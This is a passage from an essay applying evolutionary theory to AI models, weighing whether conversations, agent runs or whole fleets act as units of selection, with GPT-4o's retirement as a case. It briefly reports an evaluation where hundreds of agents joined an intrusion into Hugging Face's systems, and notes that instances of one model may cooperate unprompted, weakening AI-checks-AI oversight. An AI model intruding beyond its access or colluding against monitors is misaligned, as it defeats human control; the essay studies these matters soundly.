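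Take a model with 10 percent of serving copies that grows by 5 percent a week, while its only rival neither grows nor shrinks. In the first week, *W* is 0.1 × 1.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.005. The new share is 0.105 / 1.005, or about 10.4 percent, which is a gain of less than half a percentage point. If there are 1,000 copies at the start, the next two years look like this:

| Week | Copies of the growing model | Copies of the rival | Growing model's share |
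|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 13 | 189 | 900 | 17% |
| 26 | 356 | 900 | 28% |
| 39 | 670 | 900 | 43% |
| 52 | 1,264 | 900 | 58% |
| 104 | 15,984 | 900 | 95% |

The growing model overtakes its rival after about 45 weeks. Its share rises fastest around then, by roughly 1.2 percentage points a week. If the provider has room for only 1,000 copies in total, the same relative growth gives the same shares, so after a year there are about 584 copies of the growing model and 416 of its rival, which has lost more than half of its copies even though its performance hasn't declined.

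Real growth factors change constantly, and growth compounds, so Lo and Zhao compare lineages by the average logarithm of their growth factors. A model whose copies double in one month and halve in the next has an average growth factor of 1.25, yet it ends with the same number of copies it started with. In the equation, a single growth factor of zero keeps the number of copies at zero permanently, because every later factor multiplies zero. A weight file can recover because an archived copy, which does not count as a serving copy, can go back onto the servers.

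The growth factor combines every cause of copying, from good answers to price cuts, so a model's share can follow the equation exactly even if performance does not affect its growth.

### More copies, longer service or descendants

The equation tracks only how many copies are in service now, not how long the provider will keep the model in service or whether a developer will build a successor from its weights. A model often achieves some of these outcomes without the others, but they are easy to confuse because people might expect a good model to achieve all three.

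OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT, which gave it a huge number of users almost immediately. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired the main versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after launch. It retired GPT-5.1 on March 11 and automatically moved users' existing conversations to newer models. Low use can also lead to retirement. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT because few people used them and it wanted to serve its newest models better.

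A model that is about to retire can still have many copies. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' programs use them. It calls an API model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, but the model still works until its shutdown date. Performance isn't always the stated reason for a shutdown. In an email that a user posted as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI told API customers that it was withdrawing a set of older models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

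Sometimes a company removes copies of the weights because of how instances behave, even though demand hasn't changed. In one of the clearest known cases, in June 2025, OpenAI replaced a new version of its o4-mini model on its servers less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which are warnings about problematic material.

A model file can be in use without having descendants, since people run quantized models but seldom build on them. A developer can also train several released models from a base checkpoint that no customer ever uses, so some of the most important choices happen before release.

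### The case of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one of the most widely used models ever made, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT twice. It came out on May 13, 2024, and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, it was known inside OpenAI as a growth engine and helped produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

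OpenAI changed the model several times in that period. It released an update on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it four days later because the responses were overly agreeable. The name "GPT-4o" therefore refers to more than one checkpoint.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI did this without a notice period, although the API still offered the old models. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to simplify the product and that cost was not the reason. Willison writes that many users had found the list of models so confusing that they stayed with GPT-4o, by then over a year old, and never tried the better ones.

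The protest began within hours. Subscribers complained to Altman in a public question session on Reddit, and some said they had cancelled. Others posted on X under the tag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts with this tag from the nine days around the removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13 percent described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". People also objected to having no choice, and posts that described the change as coercion were more likely to mention users' rights.

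Only 381 accounts wrote those posts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the sample can't show what most users wanted. But the protest worked. On August 8 Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, adding that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 GPT-4o was available again to all paying users, though GPT-5 remained the default, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

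The restored GPT-4o was at a disadvantage against other models. Wu reports that Turley confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Many of GPT-4o's supporters especially valued it for such conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, OpenAI officials had given another reason in internal meetings, saying they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Doctors had linked GPT-4o to psychotic delusions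 in some users. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing involving ChatGPT users.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that protests resumed and some users tried to build their own versions of the model. This time OpenAI kept to its retirement date. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until April 3, and API access continued for the time being, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

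But the version that stayed in the API may not have been the one the protesters missed. In March 2025 OpenAI gave developers access to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that other variants would remain in the API after its removal, which Wu dates to February 17, 2026. The newest permanent version left in the API dated from November 2024, so an older checkpoint stayed in service after OpenAI had withdrawn the later one that many ChatGPT users knew.

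GPT-4o may have had descendants too, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers can imitate a personality without reusing any weights, so this doesn't show that either model started from GPT-4o's weights. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's voice and image features use "a similar base model" to GPT-4o, which suggests that close relatives remained in service, but it is unclear whether any of them descend from the retired checkpoint.

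Partly because of what its instances did, GPT-4o gained a very large number of copies, stayed in service for 641 days and was then removed from ChatGPT. The warmth that attracted users and the behavior that led to lawsuits may have had related causes. If so, the same trait increased demand for the model and later helped end its service.

### What else moves the copies

OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent of users choosing GPT-4o each day comes from a period when only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. The figure does not by itself show that users had lost interest, because the other 99.9 percent includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had been paying, for example, 2 percent of those who could choose it would have done so each day. That would still be a small minority, and GPT-5.2 may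 simply have been better for most purposes. But OpenAI gave low use as a reason for retiring the model after setting the conditions that reduced its use.

Many people had earlier used GPT-4o because it was ChatGPT's default. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default instead, the change moved most of these users to GPT-5 within days, before most people had seen any of its answers. Brand had a similar effect, because someone who opens ChatGPT out of habit is choosing a product, and OpenAI decides which weights run behind it.

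Price can change demand for a model even when its weights stay the same. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people used xAI's models on OpenRouter mostly for programming until late November 2025, when use suddenly spread to other subjects. They attribute the change to a free offer in some consumer apps, which probably brought in people who weren't developers.

Scarce chips also affect the number of copies, because a provider has to consider the cost of each answer. When OpenAI restored its older models in August 2025, it gave GPT-4.5 only to subscribers to the expensive Pro plan because, Altman explained, the model "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run it). A smaller model with slightly worse answers can end up with far more copies because each one is cheaper to run, just as an animal that needs less food may leave more offspring. Cost per answer can be a legitimate part of fitness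 because, unlike a default setting, it is a property of the weights and the way they run.

### Does it count as selection if one company decides?

A single company can directly raise or lower the number of copies of a model. One view is that this is planning, not selection. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on its first day, when the public had barely used its instances, so the company was relying on its own tests and forecasts, much as a publisher does when deciding how many copies of a new novel to print. When it removed GPT-4o to simplify a menu, the decision depended little on how well GPT-4o's instances had been doing. Hull's definition of selection requires the fates of interactors to cause the difference in replication, and in these decisions they mostly did not.

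The opposite view is that a planner is just part of the environment. Turtel argues that natural selection shapes AI whatever its developers intend. He relies on Lewontin's three conditions: members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and variants reproduce at different rates. None of these conditions depends on who does the copying. Lo and Zhao likewise treat people's decisions to fund an AI system, or restore it after a failure, as part of what determines its reproduction. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeons and other domestic animals, whose breeders decided which ones would mate. This is breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control the copying. Biologists and AI researchers may disagree about how far the comparison with domestication holds.

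Lewontin's conditions are too loose to show whether the performance of instances affects how many copies of the weights exist, because a company that picked its models by lottery would also copy them at different rates. A more useful test is whether the company would have decided differently if the instances had behaved differently. The withdrawal of o4-mini's new version passes easily, since fewer content flags would presumably have kept it in service. The return of GPT-4o also passes easily, because users had compared its answers with GPT-5's and demanded it back. GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 mostly fails the test. Its retirement in February 2026 passes in part, because the harmful conversations counted against it, though the usage figure also reflected OpenAI's own restrictions.

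No single planner controls the whole market. OpenAI can set the number of copies of each of its own models, but it can't stop a customer from moving to Claude, Gemini or an open model. The fast changes on OpenRouter, where customers choose among many companies' models, are therefore better evidence of selection than changes among one company's models.

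## Which thing is the interactor: a conversation, an agent run or the whole fleet?

When an AI agent repairs a bug, the model's last reply succeeds, and so do the run of perhaps 200 replies, the team of agents if there was one, and the fleet that serves the same weights to everybody else. Any of these might be the interactor. Biologists have similar trouble with corals and fungi, whose boundaries are unclear. Clarke (2010) argues that biologists urgently need to choose among rival accounts of the biological individual, and quotes Hull's remark that if selection acts mainly on organisms, "we had better know which entities we are to count".

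### Two tests from Hull's definition

Hull's interactor interacts with its environment "as a cohesive whole", in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. These are separate requirements, so each candidate can be tested against them separately.

A candidate passes the cohesion test if its parts work together closely enough to share one outcome. A moth passes because a bird that catches it by the wing gets the rest as well, but a swarm of moths fails because a bat can eat one and leave the others.

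A candidate passes the copying test if its replicators would have had more copies relative to their rivals had it done better, and fewer had it done worse. For an AI system, the copies to count are the weight files loaded on servers.

Sharing identical weights with every other conversation in a fleet doesn't alone make a conversation fail the copying test, because organisms with nearly identical genes can still be interactors. In summer, aphids give birth to daughters without mating, and sisters are nearly identical genetically. If a ladybird eats one sister and misses another, only the survivor goes on to have daughters. Each aphid carries its own copies of the genes, which are lost when it dies. A conversation differs because it runs on a loaded copy of the weights that other users share, and that copy stays in place when the conversation goes badly.

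### Calls and conversations

The smallest candidate is a single model call, in which a program sends the model a context and receives a reply. Within the call, the model runs once for each token, and each run is called a forward pass. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that successive passes are too weakly connected for any lasting mind to span them, since they share only the transcript and similar weights. He calls the character that users seem to meet a "persisting interlocutor illusion". His argument is about minds, but if he is right about the connections, a conversation may also be too loosely connected to count as a cohesive whole.

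Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, answer him by describing how the model works. At each layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token it has processed. One list (the key) indicates what kind of information is there, and the other (the value) holds the information. At a later token, the model forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and draws on the values in proportion to how well their keys match. These links carry a lot of information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

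Beckmann and Butlin say these links carry far more than the transcript could. That seems too strong, because a server that has deleted the stored numbers can rebuild them by running the same weights over the same transcript. This disagreement doesn't affect the cohesion test. A wrong assumption in the third reply can spoil the thirtieth either way, so the conversation has a connected outcome.

A conversation's cohesion comes from the flow of information and has little to do with location. A provider may handle one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while a single chip works on many people's conversations at once. A server is therefore a poor candidate for the interactor.

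A conversation's boundaries are less clear when the model changes partway through. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory, and he counts the thread as continuing when the model changes. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model's part in one conversation, so a conversation that changes models contains two of them. Selection on weights involves both, because users judge the whole thread but only a virtual instance belongs to a single weight file. When ChatGPT moved sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, a bad answer from that model could have put users off GPT-4o.

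A single conversation has a tiny effect on copying. If each loaded copy produces 2,000 tokens a second and a customer uses 17,280 tokens a day, an average of 0.2 a second, about 10,000 such customers would have to leave before the provider could unload one copy. A terrible conversation might drive away one of them. A single call usually matters even less because people rarely judge calls separately, except in jobs that take only one call, such as sorting an email or translating a sentence, where the call is the whole conversation.

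### Agent runs and teams of agents

A long agent run is in one respect a better candidate for the interactor than a conversation, because it often ends in a result that somebody checks. The scaffold's memory also ties the run's many calls together. A single run can sometimes affect copying. Suppose a bank gives two models one trial run each at moving an old database to a new system, then signs a large contract for the model that succeeds. The provider loads more copies of that model to serve the bank, so the successful run passes the copying test. More often, a customer averages the results of many runs before changing anything.

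However, a run may involve more than one set of weights. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. They imagine a user in 2030 whose Claude app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The user taps "Yes", and Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service built on GPT, while a cluster of cheap Qwen agents examines the router. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

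Arbel and colleagues argue that a legal penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that caused the harm. Extra copies raise a similar problem. If the customer likes the faster connection and buys more of the service, every model in the ensemble may gain copies, including one that contributed nothing.

Large teams of agents already exist. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Lo and Zhao note that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Whether those agents formed a cohesive whole depends on how they worked, not on how many there were. They share an outcome if each builds on what the others find and they produce one proof, but they are individual candidates if they work separately and somebody keeps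 the best attempt.

Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Hundreds of agents acting against one target is evidence of some cohesion. But some 500 agents in the same evaluation did not take part, whereas a moth's whole body moves together when it flies. If there was a cohesive group, it did not include every agent in the evaluation.

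Which thing is the interactor depends largely on whether the rewards go to teams or to their members. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that selecting whole groups ties each member's success to the group's, which favors behavior that helps the group. A provider would create this kind of selection if it kept or discarded whole teams based on their joint results.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant, who start with different preferences about which model to use and what general attitude to give it. The simulation repeatedly forms groups of 4 or 64 agents to play games such as the public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Less successful users then tend to imitate more successful ones. An agent's score depends on the others in its group, but imitators copy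 one user's choice of model and attitude, not the composition of the group. An agent that benefits from the pool without contributing could therefore gain imitators at its group's expense.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal arrangement that would make teams more cohesive. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", but AIs would run it, and it would have its own money and computing power. A badly organized one would squander its resources and "die", so the survivors would tend to be those that pursued coherent goals. Such a corporation would survive or fail as a unit, which would make it more like an organism than a temporary team is. It could still switch from one model to another, and then its survival would not favor any particular weights.

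### The fleet and the aspen grove

A fleet easily passes the copying test. Its provider decides how many copies of a checkpoint to load and can remove them all at once, as OpenAI did when it replaced a new version of o4-mini because of content flags. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a formal case for treating whole trained models as the units of selection. If successors inherit their parent's way of representing the world with some changes, and if a model's overall success in use makes people more likely to copy it or build on it, then trained models form a population that can evolve by selection. According to the paper, these assumptions are more plausible for controlled populations of very small models than for commercial markets.

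That argument is about lineages, which include a model's successors, while a fleet runs only one checkpoint. Hull called the things that change as a result of selection on interactors "evolvers", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy these are usually lineages. A lineage of models is therefore not an alternative to the fleet as the interactor.

The fleet has more trouble with the cohesion test. The best evidence in its favor is that its instances can fail together. Lo and Zhao, whose model treats an instance as a unit of compute, base much of their argument on such failures, because instances of one lineage share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources. But a failure shows cohesion only among the things that fail together. A power cut at a data center stops every model running there, while instances of the same models keep working elsewhere. A prompt that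 gets a model to reveal private data can work on that model's instances in every data center, but it has no such effect on an unrelated model running beside them. Of these two failures, only the second, which comes from a flaw in the weights, follows the boundary of the fleet.

Even so, things can share a flaw without working together. If a car maker fits bad brakes to 50,000 cars, it may recall them all, but the cars never acted as a whole. Most conversations in a fleet likewise have no contact with one another. They also differ greatly in behavior, which is one of Chalmers's reasons for denying that people talk to the model itself.

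In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit uses Pando, a grove of quaking aspens in Utah, as a biological comparison for this question. Pando has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. If somebody cuts down one trunk, the others stay up, so each trunk is an individual in one sense, though the whole grove is also an individual in another sense.

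Kulveit argues that people rarely have to choose between such senses when they talk about humans. Nobody who reads that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation reached the top, because in a human these go together. In an AI system they can be separate, so people who think about it as they would about a human can make two opposite errors. One is to expect too much stability and purpose from a single AI character. The other is to miss cooperation among instances that were never told to cooperate but have similar training and make similar predictions about one another.

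This matters for safety plans that set AIs to check one another, because game-theoretic predictions depend on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to get a real fight because one brain controls both hands. Two instances of one model have separate contexts, so they share less information than the two hands do, but his practical advice doesn't depend on the comparison being exact. He recommends asking whether a conclusion about safety would still hold if the AI's boundaries were different.

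Pando resembles a fleet in that losing one trunk hardly affects how many copies of its genes exist, just as one failed conversation hardly affects the number of weight files. The comparison is weaker for the roots, which physically join the trunks, whereas a fleet's instances have the same weights but normally pass nothing to each other. Kulveit asks whether a disconnected clone planted elsewhere would still count as part of Pando. A fleet spread over several data centers is more like a collection of such clones.

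A related question is where a model draws the boundary around itself. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas and colleagues explore different ways language models could conceive of their own identity and the consequences for AI safety. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) observes that a model can identify with something that exists in many places, such as its parameters, in which case that self need not end when one instance does. It describes a scenario in which a maintainer shuts down a deployment, deletes its parameters and hands its work to either an identical deployment or one from an unrelated series.

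A model that identified with its weights might see the identical substitute as itself, while one that identified with its conversation might not. These attitudes could change how the model behaves, and so how often people copy it, but they don't determine what counts as the interactor. If the maintainer starts the substitute specially for the job, the identical one leaves the number of copies unchanged and the unrelated one reduces it by one, whatever the model identifies with.

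### The Price equation

Biologists have a standard way to separate selection among groups from selection inside them. It starts from an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let *z* be some trait and *w* an entity's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. The average of *z* then changes over one generation by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

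The first term is a covariance. It multiplies each entity's distance from the average in *w* by its distance from the average in *z*, then averages the products. It is positive if entities with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term, often called the transmission term, measures how far copies differ from their originals, with more weight on originals that leave many copies.

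If the population consists of groups, the first term splits in two:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection as the covariance between groups' average fitness and their average trait. *The Price Equation Program* gives another version in which the groups themselves are the entities, so changes inside them appear in E(*w* Δ*z*).

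The two parts can have opposite signs. In the simulated colonies of *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism*, selection within colonies tended to work against altruists, so selection among colonies had to favor altruism for it to persist. *Price's equation made clear* stresses that group selection is a component of natural selection, which the equation makes explicit, rather than an extra force.

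Now take two fleets, A and B, with equal numbers of copies and equal numbers of runs. A solves 80 percent of its tasks and B solves 60 percent. By next month, A has 1.2 copies of its weights for each copy it has now, and B has 0.8. The average solve rate is 0.7 and the average growth factor is 1, so the covariance between fleets is

½ × (1.2 − 1) × (0.8 − 0.7) + ½ × (0.8 − 1) × (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

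The overall solve rate should therefore rise by two percentage points. Next month A has 60 percent of the copies, so the rate is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72 percent, up from 70 percent.

To find the within-fleet part, we score each run 1 if it solved its task and 0 if it failed. A run has no copy of its own, so it gets its fleet's growth factor. That factor is 1.2 for every run in A and 0.8 for every run in B, whether or not the run succeeded, so the covariance within each fleet is zero. A successful run does help its weights by raising the fleet's record, but it helps the weights behind the fleet's failed runs equally, because they are the same weights. The aphids differ because the survivor and her eaten sister would have had different numbers of daughters.

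Like the replicator equation, the Price equation does not show why copies increase. The result would still be 0.02 if A had gained its copies only because a popular app made it the default.

### If somebody copies the successful runs

Suppose the operators of both fleets save the context and notes of finished runs and start new runs from them, more often from those that succeeded. The fleets grow as before, but within each fleet a solved run now leaves 0.5 more copies of itself than a failed run. In A, solved runs leave 1.3 copies and failed runs leave 0.8. In B, they leave 1.0 and 0.5.

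The covariance inside a fleet is the share of solved runs, times the share of failed runs, times the difference in copies. This gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 for A and 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 for B, an average of 0.10. Selection among runs is now five times as strong as selection between fleets.

| What receives the copies | Solved run in A | Failed run in A | Solved run in B | Failed run in B | Between fleets | Within fleets |
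|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleets | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Fleets, with more copies for solved runs | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Runs alone, whatever their fleet | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The last row shows a weakness of the Price equation. A run's copies here depend only on its own result, not on its fleet. Yet the equation still gives a value of 0.01 for selection between fleets, because fleet A contains more solved runs.

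Another method, contextual analysis, measures how well a run's own result and its fleet's solve rate each predict the run's number of copies when the other is held fixed. In the first row only the fleet's rate matters, in the middle row both matter, and in the last row only the run's own result does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contextual analysis may be better in most cases with several levels, but that neither method separates the causes correctly in every kind of selection.

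How much the solve rate improves depends on how much of the advantage new runs inherit from the runs they were copied from. If they inherit all of it, the solve rate in the middle row rises by 0.02 + 0.10, from 70 to 82 percent. That might happen if the notes explain how to use an awkward piece of software that every task requires. If the successful runs were just lucky, their copies solve tasks no more often than the rest of the fleet. The transmission term is then −0.10, and the rate rises only to 72 percent, as it did without the copying. If new runs inherit half of the advantage, the rate reaches 77 percent.

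None of this copying favors some weights over others within a fleet, because every run uses the same file even as the contexts and notes multiply. A developer could also train the next checkpoint on transcripts of successful runs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls it Lamarckian evolution when later models inherit learned improvements, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. But the improvement would go into one new file that all later runs share. For single runs to resemble aphids, each would need its own changed copy of the weights, and developers would have to copy the weights of the runs that did best.

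### Where the tests disagree

With moths, both tests pick out the same thing, because the body that escapes the bird also carries the genes. With AI systems, larger candidates tend to be less cohesive but have more effect on how many copies of the weights exist. A conversation or a single agent's run is fairly cohesive but seldom changes the number of weight files on its own. A fleet's record can change that number a great deal, though its members hardly interact. Teams of agents vary widely on both tests, depending on whether their members share work and whether somebody rewards them jointly.

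A fleet's solve rate is an average of what its conversations do, but the averaging is also one of the causes of how many weight files exist. A provider looks at total traffic, or a customer at a month of results, and makes a single decision that affects all the copies. No conversation has its own separate effect on the number of weight files. This is a reason to doubt that conversations are the real interactors and that the solve rate is only an average. Biologists had a similar argument over genes. Godfrey-Smith explains that one can describe nearly all of evolution at the level of genes if one may average a gene's effects over all the bodies and surroundings it occurs in, but that this fails if the averaging distorts the real causes.

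The fleet is therefore the better choice for explaining why one checkpoint gains copies at another's expense, provided that Hull's "cohesive whole" can include a group that people treat as a unit. If the parts must cooperate more closely than that, selection on weights often has no proper interactor. A model still meets its environment in conversations and runs, so they are what to study to find out why a fleet does well. They also become interactors when people copy the contexts of successful ones, although the replicators are then the contexts rather than the weights.

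The disagreement disappears when the fleet has only one instance. If a company loads a checkpoint for a single long job, the run and the fleet are the same thing, and a failure may lead the company to unload the only copy in service.

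## Are instances like sterile workers and checkpoints like a germ line?

An ordinary instance leaves no descendants, however well it does its task. A worker ant usually leaves none either, and a skin cell's lineage ends when the body dies. Yet natural selection has shaped both the ant and the skin cell, and biologists have a well-tested explanation of how.

### Darwin's sterile ants

In Chapter VIII of *Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin admitted that he had at first thought sterile insects "actually fatal to the whole theory" of natural selection. The sterility itself troubled him less, because he could see how selection might produce workers that did not breed if the ant community gained from having them. His main difficulty was that the workers differ so much from their parents. They have no wings, some have no eyes, and their instincts are different. In an ordinary animal, useful changes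 accumulate because the offspring inherit them and vary in turn, but a worker born with slightly better jaws has no offspring to inherit them.

Darwin's solution was that selection can act on a family. His best illustration was the stock, a garden flower. Some varieties regularly produce many seedlings with double flowers, which are sterile, and a few with single flowers, which are fertile. A grower who wants double flowers has to save seed from single-flowered plants whose families include many doubles. Cattle breeders do much the same when they breed from the relatives of an animal that gave good beef. Similarly, an ant community whose sterile members had useful jaws did better than others, and its fertile males and females left more offspring, which inherited the tendency to produce workers with such jaws.

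Darwin later stated this explanation more strongly. In early editions, he wrote that selection "may be applied to the family, as well as to the individual". In 1872 he added a sentence saying that in social insects selection "has been applied to the family, and not to the individual", according to the comparison of editions at Darwin Online.

He thought it even harder to explain how sterile workers in one nest could differ from each other. He compared the small and large driver ants of West Africa to builders five feet four inches and sixteen feet tall, with the taller men's heads and jaws disproportionately large. But he also found workers of every size in between, which suggested that selection had created the extremes gradually by favoring parents that produced more of them.

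### Hamilton's rule

Darwin could not say how much a worker's help had to achieve to make up for her lost offspring. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative at its own expense can spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *r* is their relatedness. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe relatedness as the probability that two individuals share a gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings in most animals it is 0.5, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses.

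Sisters can be unusually closely related in bees, ants and wasps because males develop from unfertilized eggs. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm carry the same genes. If a honeybee queen mates with one male, her daughters share all of the half of their genes that comes from their father and, on average, half of the genes that come from their mother. Their relatedness is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, higher than the 0.5 between a mother and her daughter.

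This figure of 0.75 once seemed to explain sterile workers, but a worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25. If she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes the condition for helping as *br*<sub>sib</sub> > *cr*<sub>off</sub>, where *b* is the number of extra siblings she raises, *c* is the number of offspring she gives up, and the *r* terms are her relatedness to each. When the *r* terms are equal, they cancel, and selection favors helping if *b* is greater than *c*.

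Honeybee queens mate with many males, which lowers relatedness among their daughters. If ten fathers contribute equally, a tenth of a worker's sisters are full sisters, with a relatedness of 0.75, and the rest are half-sisters, with a relatedness of 0.25, for an average of 0.30. According to Bourke, however, insect societies with distinct castes began with queens that mated only once.

Relatedness among the cells of one body is 1, apart from new mutations, because they all descend from a single fertilized egg. Hamilton's rule then reduces to *b* > *c*, so a cell can give up founding a line of its own if this helps the body's eggs or sperm leave more copies of the same genes. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015) found that relatedness does matter after re-examining a model that had seemed to overturn some of the main results of Hamilton's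 approach.

### Why an interactor does not have to breed

A worker ant interacts as a whole with her environment, and how much food she brings back affects how many offspring her mother, the queen, can raise. The worker therefore meets Hull's definition of an interactor even though she has no offspring, and she is also a vehicle in Dawkins's sense. The gene copies in her own body are dead ends, but the queen's eggs carry other copies.

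Like a sterile worker, an AI instance can play this part, since its work can affect how many copies of the weights a provider loads. So the lack of reproduction doesn't by itself stop instances from being interactors. A separate problem is that one conversation has only a small effect. This problem also arises in large ant colonies, where losing one worker makes almost no difference to the queen.

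Two ants with much the same genes can grow into very different workers, largely because of how the colony feeds and treats them as larvae. A coding agent and a bank's chatbot may likewise run on identical weights and differ only in their prompts and tools.

Hamilton's rule applies less well. All instances of a checkpoint have the same weights, so *r* is 1 for any trait that the weights determine. An instance gives up no offspring by working for a customer, so *c* is zero and any benefit satisfies the rule. The rule explains how ancestors that could breed gave rise to descendants that do not. Instances have no such history, because engineers built them not to breed. Bourke calls workers and body cells altruists because they sacrifice offspring to help others reproduce, and by this definition an instance is not an altruist.

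Howe and colleagues add that the relevant relatedness is at the gene controlling the trait, which may differ from the average over all genes. If a habit comes from a system prompt, instances of unrelated models given that prompt may share it, while two instances of one checkpoint given different prompts may not.

### Weismann's barrier

In the 1880s and 1890s, the German biologist August Weismann argued that heredity passes only through the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. The other cells, the soma, keep the germ line alive for one lifetime, and changes to them do not reach the offspring. Biologists call this separation between soma and germ line Weismann's barrier. Weismann cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and all 901 of their young were born with normal tails.

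The barrier also protects the body from its own cells. A mutation that makes a liver cell multiply may benefit that cell's descendants for a time, but they die with the body. Howe and colleagues describe cancer cells as short-sighted cheats for this reason. A few cancers outlive their original hosts by passing directly between animals, including contagious tumors in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams.

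For a closed model, the file in the developer's storage corresponds to the germ line, since the developer can train a successor from it. The copies loaded on servers hold the same numbers but are more like the DNA in body cells, because nothing goes back from them to the stored file. They differ from the stored file in position, as the DNA in a chicken's wing differs from the DNA in its egg.

The comparison is also useful for agents that start copies of themselves. Cells in a body divide, but Howe and colleagues do not count this as reproduction, since only a few cells can found a new organism. By the same standard, an agent that starts seventeen helpers has not reproduced, because the helpers are like new cells in the same body.

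Some animals have no barrier between the germ line and the rest of the body. One laboratory strain of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* has reproduced for decades only by splitting, with each piece growing into a whole worm. Open models are more like these flatworms. Anyone who has downloaded the weights to run them can also train them further and publish the result, so almost any copy can become an ancestor of later models.

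### What developers feed back

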